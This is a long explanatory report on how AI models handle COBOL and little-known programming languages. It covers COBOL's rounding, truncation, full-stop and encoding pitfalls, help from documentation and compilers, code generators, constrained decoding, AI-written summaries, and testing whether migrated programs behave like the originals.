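Micro Focus' COBOL follows the same rule as IBM's compiler, according to the company's *The ROUNDED Phrase*. RPG, an old IBM business language, also cuts off extra decimals by default, according to Tomassetti, whose firm specialises in tools for programming languages.

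### Missing digits, full stops and shared memory

COBOL can also cut digits off the front of a number, where they matter far more. When a program moves a number into a shorter field, COBOL lines up the decimal points and drops the digits that don't fit. In an example from IBM's manual, moving 12,345 into a two-digit field leaves 45. If a model declares a balance with six digits before the decimal point, a customer with $1,000,450.00 will appear to have $450.00.

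For calculations, a programmer can add an ON SIZE ERROR instruction, which runs if the result is too large for its field and leaves the old value in place. Without it, COBOL shortens the number to fit, stores it and continues. The MOVE statement, which copies a value from one field to another, has no such option.

A full stop can change which customers a rule applies to. In this program, every overdrawn customer gets a warning, and those overdrawn for more than five days also pay a fee:

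```cobol
IF BALANCE < 0
    IF DAYS-OVERDRAWN > 5
        MOVE 25.00 TO FEE
    END-IF
    PERFORM SEND-WARNING
END-IF
```

Here is almost the same program in an older style, with full stops instead of END-IF:

```cobol
IF BALANCE < 0
    IF DAYS-OVERDRAWN > 5
        MOVE 25.00 TO FEE.
    PERFORM SEND-WARNING.
```

According to IBM's manual, a full stop ends every statement that is still open. The full stop after FEE therefore ends both IFs, and the program sends a warning to every customer, including those with money in their accounts. Both versions compile. COBOL ignores the indentation here, which makes the warning look like part of the first IF. Python uses indentation to group lines, so a reader who knows Python is especially likely to misread the second version.

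A model translating old code can make the opposite mistake. If it follows the indentation, the new program will warn only overdrawn customers, which may be what the original programmer intended but differs from what the old program does.

REDEFINES, which gives one area of memory two descriptions, is harder to translate because many modern languages have no direct equivalent. IBM's *REDEFINES clause* explains that this lets different kinds of record share the same space when only one applies at a time. In one of the manual's examples, six digits can hold either an employee's half-monthly pay with two decimal places or a weekly wage with three. The digits 123456 are $1,234.56 as half-monthly pay and $123.456 as a weekly wage. The program has to determine which description applies, often from a code elsewhere in the record.

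If a model turns the two descriptions into two separate Java variables, changing one no longer changes the other. Using the wrong description also produces a number rather than an error message. In another example from the manual, a two-digit text field contains 8. A second description treats the same two bytes as a binary number, so a program that uses it gets −3,848.

That result depends on EBCDIC, the character code used on IBM mainframes, which represents the text "08" as the bytes F0 and F8. Most other computers use ASCII or codes based on it, which represent the same text as the bytes 30 and 38. A program that reads those bytes in the same order gets 12,344. A program that relies on such a detail can therefore give different results after a bank moves it to another computer, even if nobody has changed the code.

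EBCDIC also affects sorting because it puts letters before digits, the reverse of ASCII. According to IBM's manual, COBOL's MERGE statement, which combines sorted files, compares text in EBCDIC order unless the program specifies another. Account A100 therefore comes before account 1A00 on a mainframe, but after it in Java's usual order.

Sort order matters when a batch program matches two sorted files. Suppose the program compares the next customer with the next payment and moves forward in whichever file has the lower account number. The files are sorted with letters before digits, so the next customer is A100, followed by 1A00, and the next payment is for 1A00. A Java version using its usual order treats 1A00 as lower than A100, so it processes the payment before reaching customer 1A00 and lists it as having no matching customer. If every test account number contains only digits, the COBOL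 and Java versions will agree and the tests will pass.

### Settings outside the source code

Sometimes the result depends on a compiler setting, so a model or reviewer can't predict it from the source code alone. IBM's compiler, for example, has a setting called TRUNC that affects binary number fields. With TRUNC(STD), the program cuts a number down to the digits in the field's declaration. With TRUNC(BIN), it keeps extra digits if they fit in the memory reserved for the field, as IBM's documentation shows. The field that contained 45 in the earlier example could keep the full 12,345 under TRUNC(BIN).

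Another setting, ARITH, affects how precisely a program calculates intermediate results, according to IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision*. Programs compiled with versions 5 and 6 of IBM's COBOL rounded some intermediate values to 33 decimal places, where version 4.2 had used 31. The same code could therefore give different results in the newer versions, so IBM issued a fix.

### What newer models still get wrong

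Most of these error counts come from older models. GPT-4o, the strongest general model in the COBOLAssist study, came out in 2024. The study by Nogueira and colleagues appeared in August 2026 but tested models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without a compiler, these models still made basic mistakes, including undeclared variables and missing imports.

The best models probably now rarely leave compile errors in finished translations from COBOL. With enough reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in nearly all the migrations in OpenAI's October 2026 test, and a program has to compile before it can pass any tests. There is less evidence about newly written COBOL, because the published scores don't separate compile errors from crashes and wrong answers.

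Programs that compile still often contain faults. In Vals AI's October 2026 test, most of GPT-6 Astra's migrations between modern languages passed at least half their tests, but none passed them all. Those that passed half must have compiled, so the compiler did not catch their remaining faults. Some may have crashed on particular inputs, and others may have produced wrong output. These programs were not in COBOL, but compilers cannot detect a wrong business rule in any language.

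Models can also make silent errors when they read COBOL. In 2026, the mainframe magazine TechChannel reported on an attempt to extract the rules from a COBOL system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the run that found the most rules, Claude Code also made the most errors, including nine wrong dollar amounts. Four of them were:

| Rule | Amount in the code | Claude Code's amount |
|---|---|---|
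| 2016 IP limit | $1,288 | $1,300 |
| 2017 IP limit | $1,316 | $1,340 |
| 2015 outlier threshold | $2,775 | $2,900 |
| 2017 outlier threshold | $3,825 | $3,325 |

The amounts appear to come from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, where an outlier threshold helps determine when a hospital gets extra money for an unusually expensive case. A program written from these notes would set the 2017 threshold $500 too low. It would compile and run, and a reviewer comparing it with the notes would find that they matched.

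## How much do reference documentation and programming tools help?

Like a programmer working in an unfamiliar language, an AI model can look up functions in the manual, try them, and read the compiler's message when something fails. In experiments published in 2026, compiler messages helped the models more than manuals did, though mainly with code that would otherwise not have compiled.

### Looking up one function

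Retrieval means finding relevant passages of documentation and placing them in the model's prompt. Suppose a model that knows Python but has never seen Gleam has to sort a list of numbers. A Python programmer would write `sorted(numbers)`. Gleam has no built-in function of that name, so its compiler would reject the line. With retrieval, the work goes like this:

1. Before any task arrives, software splits the Gleam documentation into paragraphs and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Paragraphs on similar subjects get similar numbers.
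2. A model breaks the task into steps in plain English and writes a search question for each, such as "How to sort a list?"
3. The software converts the question into numbers too, and picks the five paragraphs that match it most closely. One of them describes `list.sort`, which needs a second input, a function for comparing two items.
4. A model summarises these paragraphs, and the software adds the summary to the prompt.
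5. The model writes `list.sort(numbers, by: int.compare)`.
6. The compiler checks the line, and tests check the result.

Giagnorio and colleagues prepared prompts in this way for Gleam and MoonBit, the two no-resource languages in their study.

The search can return the wrong paragraphs, and *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) warns that irrelevant text can make the generated code worse. Even the right paragraph doesn't guarantee a correct program. If the task was to put the largest number first, the line above compiles but sorts the list in the wrong order.

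Retrieval seems to help most with material the model has rarely seen. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found retrieval particularly useful for less common libraries (collections of ready-made functions). In their tests of 1,017 features of such libraries in Python, removing the code examples from the documentation lowered accuracy from 66–82% to 22–39%, according to *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026).

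### Training a model on a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues compared retrieval with few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt. For each problem, software searched a collection of Gleam or MoonBit functions and added the five most similar. Few-shot prompting beat retrieval in 15 of 24 comparisons and removed more grammar mistakes, but neither helped much with hard problems. With five examples, GPT-4o solved only 1.2% of the hard problems in Gleam, and o3-mini solved about 12% in MoonBit.

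Retrieval might have failed because it missed the right pages. To test this, the researchers selected the documentation that the test problems required and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condense it into a short manual for each language, with examples. Two of the researchers checked the manuals by hand against the official documentation. A real user couldn't choose documentation this way, because nobody knows all future tasks in advance. Even with the manual in its prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 1.8% of the hard problems in Gleam and 6.6% in MoonBit.

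The other methods change the model itself. Fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of descriptions and matching functions. Further pre-training uses whole files of code and documentation, and trains the model to predict the next fragment of text, as in its original training. This method can use far more of the available material because the code needs no descriptions. For Gleam, the researchers had about eight times as much text for further pre-training as for fine-tuning.

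Further pre-training has a drawback. It can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to a base model, an earlier version that continues text but hasn't yet learned to follow requests. They then restored that ability by weight transfer. A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. If a developer has released both a base version and an instruction-following version, subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the changes that taught the model to follow instructions. The researchers added these changes to the model they had trained on Gleam:

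new weights = Gleam-trained weights + (instruction-following weights − base weights)

This is simple arithmetic that an ordinary processor can do, with no more training. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which had solved under 1% of the hard problems without help, the results were:

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked manual | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
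| Further pre-training and weight transfer | 26.1% | 32.6% |

This model and a smaller one together averaged just over 15% with further pre-training and just over 25% with weight transfer across both languages.

Training also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Without help, about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in these languages were grammar errors, which a compiler catches. After fine-tuning or further pre-training, grammar errors made up less than a fifth of the Qwen models' failures. Most of the remaining faulty programs were grammatical but crashed or failed a test.

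A bank could train a model the same way on its own COBOL, and it would have plenty of material. But weight transfer requires an open model with both versions available, so the bank couldn't use it on GPT-6 Astra or other models whose weights are secret. The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, so a newer closed model with no special training might do better than the bank's trained model.

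### GPT-5 learns Idris

In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 different kinds of help with Idris, a language it knew poorly. Idris had 2,275 public repositories on GitHub, compared with 24 million for Python. Its compiler is unusually strict. For example, a list's type can include its length, so the compiler can reject a program that might take the first item of an empty list.

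Researchers at the University of Southern California were looking for a programming language they had never heard of. Most of them couldn't tell whether the model's code was right, according to ITPro's *'AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training'*.

GPT-5 attempted 56 Idris exercises from Exercism, a website for learning programming. These were all of the site's Idris exercises except the introductory "Hello, World!". One asks for a function that applies an operation, such as squaring, to every item in a collection. GPT-5 received the instructions and some starter code and had one attempt at each exercise. It solved 22, or 39%. On the exercises that Exercism also offers in other languages, it solved 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, a less common language.

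Li and Krishnamachari then tried several kinds of help on the exercises that GPT-5 had failed. Each trial started again from the original result:

| Help | Exercises solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 39% |
| Failed tests from Exercism, one round | 27 | 48% |
| Failed tests from Exercism, five rounds | 27 | 48% |
| Guide to common errors | 30 | 54% |
| Idris reference manual | 34 | 61% |
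| Compiler messages and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 | 96% |

(The paper also says that 33 exercises were unsolved at the start, which would make the first score 23. The gains it lists fit 23 as well.)

The researchers collected the error messages from GPT-5's first attempts, and GPT-5 wrote the guide to common errors by sorting them into types and explaining how to avoid each one. The reference manual was an existing description of the language. In both cases, GPT-5 received relevant passages through retrieval.

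In the last method, a computer compiled each program and sent any error messages back to GPT-5, which revised the code. Once the program compiled, the computer ran the tests and sent back any failures. This continued until the program passed or reached the limit of 20 rounds.

One exercise asks for a program that answers "Sure." to a question and "Whoa, chill out!" to shouting. GPT-5's first version looked reasonable but used syntax and library functions that Idris doesn't have. Over five rounds, it removed the unsupported parts, wrote the missing functions itself and passed. Two other exercises were still unsolved after 20 rounds because each fix caused new compile errors elsewhere.

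The comparison somewhat favors the compiler, because GPT-5 apparently had up to 20 attempts with it but only one with the manual, and the compiler method also included test results. Nobody tried the manual with 20 attempts. But extra attempts alone probably don't explain the difference, because five rounds of failed test results from Exercism were no better than one. On the hardest exercises, GPT-5 also spent most of its rounds fixing compile errors and needed few more to pass the tests.

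The 96% score may also be inflated. GPT-5 could see the test failures and keep revising its code until the tests passed, whereas most benchmarks hide their tests. Li and Krishnamachari acknowledge that some Exercism solutions may also have been in its training data.

### Why an error message can help more than a manual

GPT-5's errors in Idris were mostly simple. On its first attempts, the compiler reported 123 undefined names and 111 ambiguous expressions, but only 11 type mismatches. The programs usually followed a sensible plan but used names that were undefined or ambiguous. An error message usually identifies the wrong name in the program, whereas a manual contains the correct names among thousands of other facts.

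To use a manual well, a model also has to look up the right topic. A model that wrongly treats `N MOD 2` as valid COBOL is unlikely to look up MOD, but the compiler will reject the line anyway. The compiler also applies the rules of the version in use, while a manual may describe an older version.

A compiler can only help with mistakes that it detects. It accepts a COBOL interest calculation with or without the word ROUNDED, and only the manual explains the difference. The manual helps only if the model looks up COMPUTE, which it may not do because the statement seems to need no explanation.

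Compiler messages helped less with COBOL. In the repair study by Dau and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-4o's programs compiled after the repairs, but most still failed their tests. GPT-4o didn't receive the test failures, whereas GPT-5 did in the Idris experiment, and a COBOL compiler checks much less than an Idris compiler, which helps to explain the weaker result.

Krishnamachari told ITPro that clear and correct feedback might let people build AI tools for tasks they can't do themselves. But in his experiment, people who knew the right answers had already written the tests. A bank whose COBOL experts have retired may have a working compiler but no such tests.

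### Programs that write programs

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents on languages that people designed as curiosities. They used EsoLang-Bench, a benchmark that Sharma and Chopra had published earlier. It has 80 short problems in each language, such as sorting numbers. These were the four languages:

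- **Brainfuck** has eight commands, each a single character, and no variables or named functions.
- **Befunge-98** arranges commands on a grid, and the program can move through them in any of four directions.
- **Whitespace** consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Shakespeare** programs look like the script of a play.

Every agent received a short reference guide to the language, could run its programs any number of times, and could submit three answers to each problem. An answer had to pass all six hidden tests.

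GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. All six agents had scored within seven points of each other on a well-known benchmark of repairs to Python projects. Since all the agents had the same guides, the differences came from how they used them.

The two strongest agents often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly, but its direct attempt at the fourth problem, adding two whole numbers, was 1,884 characters long and failed. Brainfuck stores numbers in a row of numbered cells, and the programmer has to keep track of which cell the program is using. Opus 4.6 then wrote a Python program that named the cells, tracked which one was in use and printed the Brainfuck code. The generated code was 24,500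 characters long and passed every test. Opus 4.6 reused the Python code for later problems.

Sharma and colleagues then forbade the agents to generate code from another language. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command-line access, which may account for part of the drop. When the agents could generate code from JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, they kept most or all of their advantage, so the benefit came from working in a language they knew.

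The researchers also tried to teach this method to weaker agents. Some received a written description of it, and others also received Python code for building generators, with no solved problems:

| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved | With written advice | With advice and Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

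As with Idris, a working tool helped much more than text, except for the weakest agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be able to write more of these programs directly.

### Reviewing generated code

If an agent writes a Python program that generates COBOL and a bank receives only the COBOL, a reviewer may face thousands of repetitive lines without access to the program that contains the decisions behind them. If someone then corrects the COBOL by hand, rerunning the Python program will overwrite the correction.

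Banks already rely on generated code, because compilers turn their programs into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Thousands of organisations have used mainstream compilers for years and reported their faults, whereas a code generator written by an AI agent may be only a few hours old.

A mistake in the generator can also appear in every program it produces. Suppose the Python program contains this line:

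```python
print("COMPUTE INTEREST ROUNDED = " + formula)
```

Every interest calculation will now round, including those that should cut off the extra digits. Someone who knows only Python can understand this line and still miss the mistake, which is in the COBOL text that the line prints. But once someone fixes the generator to round only where it should, rerunning it corrects all the programs.

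The bank should therefore ask for the generator and keep it with the rest of its code. A reviewer can read the generator, run it again and check that it produces exactly the COBOL the bank received. Someone who knows COBOL still needs to read the output, or at least an example of each kind of statement. Strict line-by-line review would cover both the generator and the COBOL. Sharma and colleagues scored programs only by hidden tests, so their results don't show how well people can review code like this.

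### Grammar rules, type checks and static analysis

Other tools look for mistakes without running the program. Each can rule out certain faults:

| Tool | What it can guarantee | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-constrained generation | A finished program follows the language's grammar | Undeclared names, wrong types, wrong results |
| Type checking | The program uses each value as its type allows | Formulas, rounding, missing rules |
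| Static analysis | The program contains none of certain fault patterns, if the tool can find every case | Any fault that the tool has no rule for |

Grammar-constrained generation checks code as the model writes it, one token (a short fragment of text) at a time. Before accepting a token, a checker tests whether any valid program could begin with the text so far, including that token. If not, the model has to choose another.

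Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, extended this method to types. They give an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. A model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` turns text into a whole number, but `num` is already a number. These are three possible continuations:

- `;` breaks the grammar, because the bracket is still open.
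- `, 10)` is grammatical, but it gives the function a number where it requires text.
- `.toString()` first converts the number to text, so it is valid.

A grammar checker blocks only the first. A type checker also blocks the second, which the model CodeLlama 34B wrote when neither checker was used. Grammar errors made up only 6% of the compile errors in the TypeScript programs that Mündler and colleagues tested, so grammar rules alone could prevent few of them. Adding type rules more than halved the compile errors, but raised the number of correct new programs and translations by only 3.5–5.5%.

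*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same method on the same six models. In all 24 comparisons, the models solved fewer problems with the constraints than without them. For example, Qwen2.5 solved 72.3% of one problem set with the constraints and 82.3% without them.

The main reason, according to Biagiola and colleagues, is that the checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, so it rejects some valid code, such as a call to a function defined later in the program. The model then has to continue with code it would not normally generate, and sometimes keeps going until it runs out of time. Such cases were only about 3.5% of Qwen2.5's attempts in that example, however, so the constraints must have harmed other attempts too. With a complete set of grammar rules, constrained generation outperformed unconstrained generation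 by 2.5% for a large model and up to 54% for a small one.

A bank would need complete rules for its own dialect of COBOL, since rules written for GnuCOBOL might reject valid IBM code. It would also need to control each token the model generates, which is practical mainly with open models.

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a method intended to provide a stronger guarantee, that a script will finish and run without errors. Such a script could still produce a wrong result, such as an incorrect interest calculation.

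Static analysis checks code for likely faults without running it. SonarQube, a code checker from Sonar, has a COBOL rule against moving a value into a field that is too small for it. This rule could catch the error that turns a balance of $1,000,450.00 into $450.00. The field sizes are in the source code, so the tool can compare them without using customer data.

But the tool can't tell whether a balance will ever be too large for its field, or whether the programmer meant to drop the digits. Old programs, for example, sometimes move a four-digit year into a two-digit field to get the last two digits. Someone has to read each warning and decide whether it points to a real fault. If a program is missing its rule for 29 February, the tool gives no warning, because nothing in the remaining code is faulty. Sonar sells its COBOL analyser, so it has an interest in presenting such checks as valuable,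 and a list of them doesn't show how many of a bank's real faults the tool would find.

Less common languages often have fewer tools. The developers of Gleam and MoonBit had to write their own parsers, which split code into its grammatical parts and are the starting point for most analysis. A company with an in-house language would probably have to do the same. Mainframe assembler does little to stop a programmer from treating the bytes of a name as a number. A new language with a strict compiler, such as Idris, can therefore be easier to check than an old one with far more users.

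### When the rules survive only in the code

A COBOL manual explains what COMPUTE does, but not why a bank charges a fee after five days overdrawn. The bank may have no document that explains the fee either. Models can read the old program and write the missing description, but that description may be wrong or incomplete.

*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written summaries of code from CardDemo, a credit card system that Amazon wrote in COBOL for demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model by late 2026, summarised sections of the code. Experts with at least 15 years of mainframe experience wrote their own summaries and compared them with the model's. The paper reports 100 sections, but its results table includes only 30. The experts accepted 22 of those 30 summaries.

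The most common problem was omission, which was clear in eight summaries: three left out file error handling, three left out unusual cases, and two described data checks incompletely. In another example from the paper, the summary mentioned only that the code "generates reports", not that it produced three kinds of report, each with different rules for what to include.

The researchers also tried to predict which summaries people could use without review. They combined Claude's certainty about its wording with another model's rating of how much of the code the summary covered. Seventeen summaries scored highly, and the experts accepted 16 of them. At the same rates, a bank with 10,000 summaries would leave about 5,700 unread, and about 330 of those would be faulty. This estimate rests on only 17 summaries, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

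The paper also proposes comparing summaries from several models, but this experiment used summaries from only one. Comparison is also limited because different models can make the same mistake. Several of the researchers work for Infosys, an IT services company that uses the system on its customers' code.

An earlier study, *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025), also found more omissions than inventions. It compared AI explanations of 54 COBOL functions with the original programmers' comments. The explanations scored 0.995 out of 1 for avoiding invented content but only 0.773 for covering what the comments said. The comments may have been incomplete, so the explanations could have missed more than this score shows. Longer documents can still contain wrong details, such as the nine incorrect dollar amounts in Claude Code's notes on the Medicare program.

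A wrong amount is easier to find if the description cites the code it came from. The system in *AgentModernize* (2026) attaches a file name, line numbers and a confidence rating to each rule it extracts, so a reviewer can open those lines and compare the amounts. These references don't directly reveal a missing rule, but software could list every line of code that no rule refers to for a person to read. Infosys also links descriptions to code by instructing the model to copy every line into its output, in order, with a description beside it. An ordinary program could check that no line is missing, though a person would still have to judge the descriptions.

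Running the old program is another way to check a description of it. In *LegacyCodeBench*, Nikita and Thiyagarajan (2026) extracted claims from AI-written documentation of 200 COBOL programs and tested them by running the programs. For example, if the documentation says that customers pay a fee after more than five days overdrawn, a tester can run the program with five days and then with six, and only the second run should produce a fee.

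The five AI systems in that study scored 86–92% overall. Half of each score came from tests of the programs' behaviour, on which all five scored 89–91%. The rest depended on the completeness and quality of the documentation, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of the programs had correct documentation. The benchmark also penalises vague descriptions, which would otherwise score well because they make few claims that a test could disprove. The results come from the website of Kalmantic Labs, the small company that built the benchmark.

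Even an accurate description of a program may record an old mistake as a rule. For example, a misplaced full stop can make a COBOL program send every customer an overdraft warning. A model could correctly write "the program sends a warning to all customers", and a test run would confirm it, but someone at the bank would still have to decide whether the new program should do the same.

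## How can a rewritten program be shown to behave like the old one?

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs and effects for every input that matters. Effects include database updates, messages to other systems and files for the next job. Nobody can test every input, because a single nine-digit field has a billion possible values and a program may read dozens of fields. According to *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), there is also no procedure that can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and the proof tools that work in special cases can't handle the differences between COBOL and Java. Most of the evidence therefore comes from running both programs on chosen inputs and comparing the results.

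### The old program as test oracle

A test oracle is the source a tester uses to determine the correct output. For new software, it may be a written specification or a person who knows the rules. In a migration, the tester can run the old program and use its output as the oracle, even if nobody at the organization can read the code.

A program's results depend on the compiler and the computer as well as the source code, so the source code alone is not enough to establish how the old program behaves. HKU SPACE's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a repost of an article by Asa Kalavade of Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports that this surprises many customers. The most reliable oracle is the compiled program running on the bank's own mainframe with its everyday settings.

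When the old program serves as the test oracle, the new one has to reproduce its unintended behaviour too. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, call some of this behaviour "broken-as-usual", meaning it never matched the product's definition but has become part of the product over time. Suppose a COBOL program cuts surnames to 15 letters by mistake, and the company that prints the bank's cards has since built its software around that limit. A Java version that sends full names would be more correct, but it could stop the cards from printing.

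To pass, the new program also has to copy obvious bugs, such as the overdraft warning that goes to every customer because of a misplaced full stop. Ferenczi and colleagues, who work at American Express, accept this and recommend moving the program with its behaviour unchanged, then improving it. This also makes the comparison easier to read. If the bank fixed the warning during the migration, the comparison would show a difference for every customer with money in the account, and a new mistake affecting 50 of them would be easy to overlook.

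### Replaying recorded inputs and outputs

The simplest method is to record what the old program receives and produces, then give the new program the same inputs and compare the outputs. For a monthly interest program, the recording would include the interest rates, the date, and the account file before and after the run. IBM sells a tool, Test Accelerator for Z, that records tests on a COBOL service and reuses them on its Java replacement.

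The new program has to start with the same stored data and the same date, or its answers will differ even if the code is correct. Someone also has to decide which differences to ignore, such as the time printed at the top of a report, and each exception can hide a real fault. Recording production data also takes planning. The article that HKU SPACE reposted describes teams that converted all their code and then stalled because nobody had arranged to record it. AWS sells a service that includes this kind of recording.

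Recorded data is good at revealing faults in everyday arithmetic. Even a short recording would expose the rounding mistake in the earlier interest example, because the mistake affects about half of all accounts. But recorded data can't test a rule that no customer triggered during the recording.

### Feeding new inputs to both versions

In differential testing, a tester runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. The tester can make up the inputs, because the old program's output is the expected result. It is hard to find inputs that reach the rarely used parts of the program.

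American Express tried this on a 33,429-line COBOL program that resembled its production software. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, replaced the database, files and other outside systems with a list of prepared answers. For example, the first database lookup might return a certain customer, and the next file read might report the end of the file. The COBOL and Java programs both took their answers from the same list in order, so neither needed a real database.

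AI coding agents proposed the inputs and the prepared answers, aiming at parts of the program that no test had reached. A test counted only if the COBOL program behaved identically when it ran again from a clean start. Ordinary software then compared the two programs' displayed text, outside operations, final variable values and some of their output files. It also compared the order in which they first entered each paragraph (a named block of code in COBOL).

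The finished set of 849 tests reached 96% of the paragraphs and 78% of the branches, where a branch is one possible outcome of a decision such as an IF. The tests exposed 61 defects in the Java, which the agents repaired. After the repairs, the two programs agreed on all 849 tests, and a complete run of both took about 12 minutes.

The researchers then checked how much this agreement was worth. They planted 450 faults in the Java program, one at a time, and reran the tests. The tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6%. These are the results for faults in code that at least one test reached:

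| Planted fault | Reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to another paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
| Changed comparison operator | 43 | 22 |
| Wrong position in memory shared through REDEFINES | 19 | 6 |
| Wrong item in a list, off by one | 37 | 11 |
| AND swapped with OR | 45 | 13 |
| Wrong sign on a decimal number | 37 | 6 |
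| Changed rounding or precision | 35 | 0 |

The Java program could therefore round wrongly in any of those 35 places and still agree with the COBOL on all 849 tests. The researchers examined 32 of the uncaught changes. Six could not affect the program's behaviour, but tests with other input values would have caught the remaining 26.

A test designed to reach a line of code can use almost any amount. If it uses a balance of $100 at 3% a year, the monthly interest is exactly 25 cents, so the test can't reveal a rounding fault. Real balances would probably have caught many of the rounding faults, but American Express used no customer data. A bank can use recorded data to test varied amounts and invented inputs to test rare branches.

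The comparison had other gaps. For 36,362 writes, it checked that the Java program had written a record but not what the record contained. The tests left out runs that ended in an error. The COBOL program ran under GnuCOBOL on an ordinary workstation, so the tests could miss differences between that compiler and a mainframe's.

Three months earlier, the American Express team had reported agreement on all 166 tests of a smaller program, with 4,114 lines. Ferenczi and colleagues warned that their comparison could miss differences in rounding, though they had not yet seen this happen. The planted faults make that result less reassuring, because they show that tests like these can miss a rounding fault every time.

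### Generating tests by symbolic execution

Symbolic execution works out from the code which inputs lead to which branch. This COBOL paragraph has two branches:

```cobol
SET-FEE.
    IF DAYS-OVERDRAWN > 5
        MOVE 25.00 TO FEE
    ELSE
        MOVE 0 TO FEE
    END-IF.
```

If DAYS-OVERDRAWN is a two-digit field, a tool would create the tests like this:

1. It replaces DAYS-OVERDRAWN with an unknown, d, which can be any whole number from 0 to 99.
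2. At the IF, it follows both paths and writes down the condition for each. The fee is $25 if d > 5, and zero if d ≤ 5.
3. A constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of conditions, picks one value for each path, such as 40 and 0.
4. The tester runs the COBOL paragraph with each value and records the fee.
5. The tester runs the Java version with the same values and compares the fees.

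Two tests are enough to reach both branches, but a short recording might not include anyone overdrawn for more than five days. Larger programs have too many paths to test every one. Ten IFs in a row can produce 1,024 combinations, so most tools try only to reach each branch at least once. Two tests might do that for all ten IFs, but they would miss a fault that appears only when the third condition is true and the seventh is false. Tools also stop following a loop after a limited number of rounds.

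Tests can reach every branch and still miss an error at the boundary between branches. Suppose the Java version charges the fee from day five instead of day six. It still gives the right fee for 40 days and for 0 days, so both tests pass. Only a test with exactly five days would reveal the fault.

In an example from *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026), a COBOL program taxes income up to and including $191,950 at 24%, while a faulty Python version applies that rate only below $191,950. Tests at $30,000, $75,000 and $150,000 all pass. For an income of exactly $191,950, the COBOL program calculates $46,068 in tax and the Python program calculates $61,424.

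Blain's tool finds this case by describing both programs as formulas and having the solver look for any income at which they disagree. But the tool can describe only simple code. In two public demonstration applications from Amazon and IBM, it could fully handle only one of 712 paragraphs.

### IBM's tests for COBOL-to-Java translation

IBM uses symbolic execution to test the output of watsonx Code Assistant for Z, its commercial AI tool for translating COBOL into Java. IBM first presented the method in *Automated Validation of COBOL to Java Transformation* at a conference in October 2024. *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes it in more detail.

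The tool tests one paragraph at a time. One of their examples comes from GenApp, IBM's demonstration program for an insurance company, and adds a new customer to a database. Depending on a setting, either the program supplies the customer number or the database chooses one. The program then checks SQLCODE, a status code from the database that is zero if the insertion worked. Two settings and two outcomes make four paths. For the path where the program supplies the number and the insertion works, the test goes like this:

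1. Symbolic execution determines that the setting must be "ON" and SQLCODE must be 0. The tool adds a customer number, 1000, and the names "ABC" and "DEF".
2. On a mainframe, a debugger pauses the COBOL program at the first line of the paragraph and fills in these values.
3. When the program reaches the insertion, the debugger records the values on their way to the database, skips the insertion and sets SQLCODE to 0.
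4. At the last line, the debugger records the program's final values.
5. The tool finds the Java statements that correspond to the COBOL insertion. It writes a Java test that replaces them with a mock, which imitates the database's reply without storing anything.
6. The test runs the Java code and compares its values with the recorded ones.

The tester needs no database for this and can make an insertion fail by choosing another SQLCODE. File operations and calls to other programs work the same way. Because the COBOL runs on a real mainframe, the expected values come from IBM's compiler and character encoding.

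Hans and colleagues mainly measured how many branches the generated tests reached:

| Source of the COBOL | Paragraphs | Paragraphs with every branch reached |
|---|---|---|
| Two IBM demonstration applications | 51 | 84% |
| IBM's internal compiler tests | 94,524 | 92.8% |
| StarCoder, a public collection of code | 2,871 | 94.3% |

The first row is the hardest of the three because it includes only paragraphs with more than one path. In the StarCoder collection, 2,352 of the 2,871 paragraphs needed just one test, so reaching every branch was usually easy.

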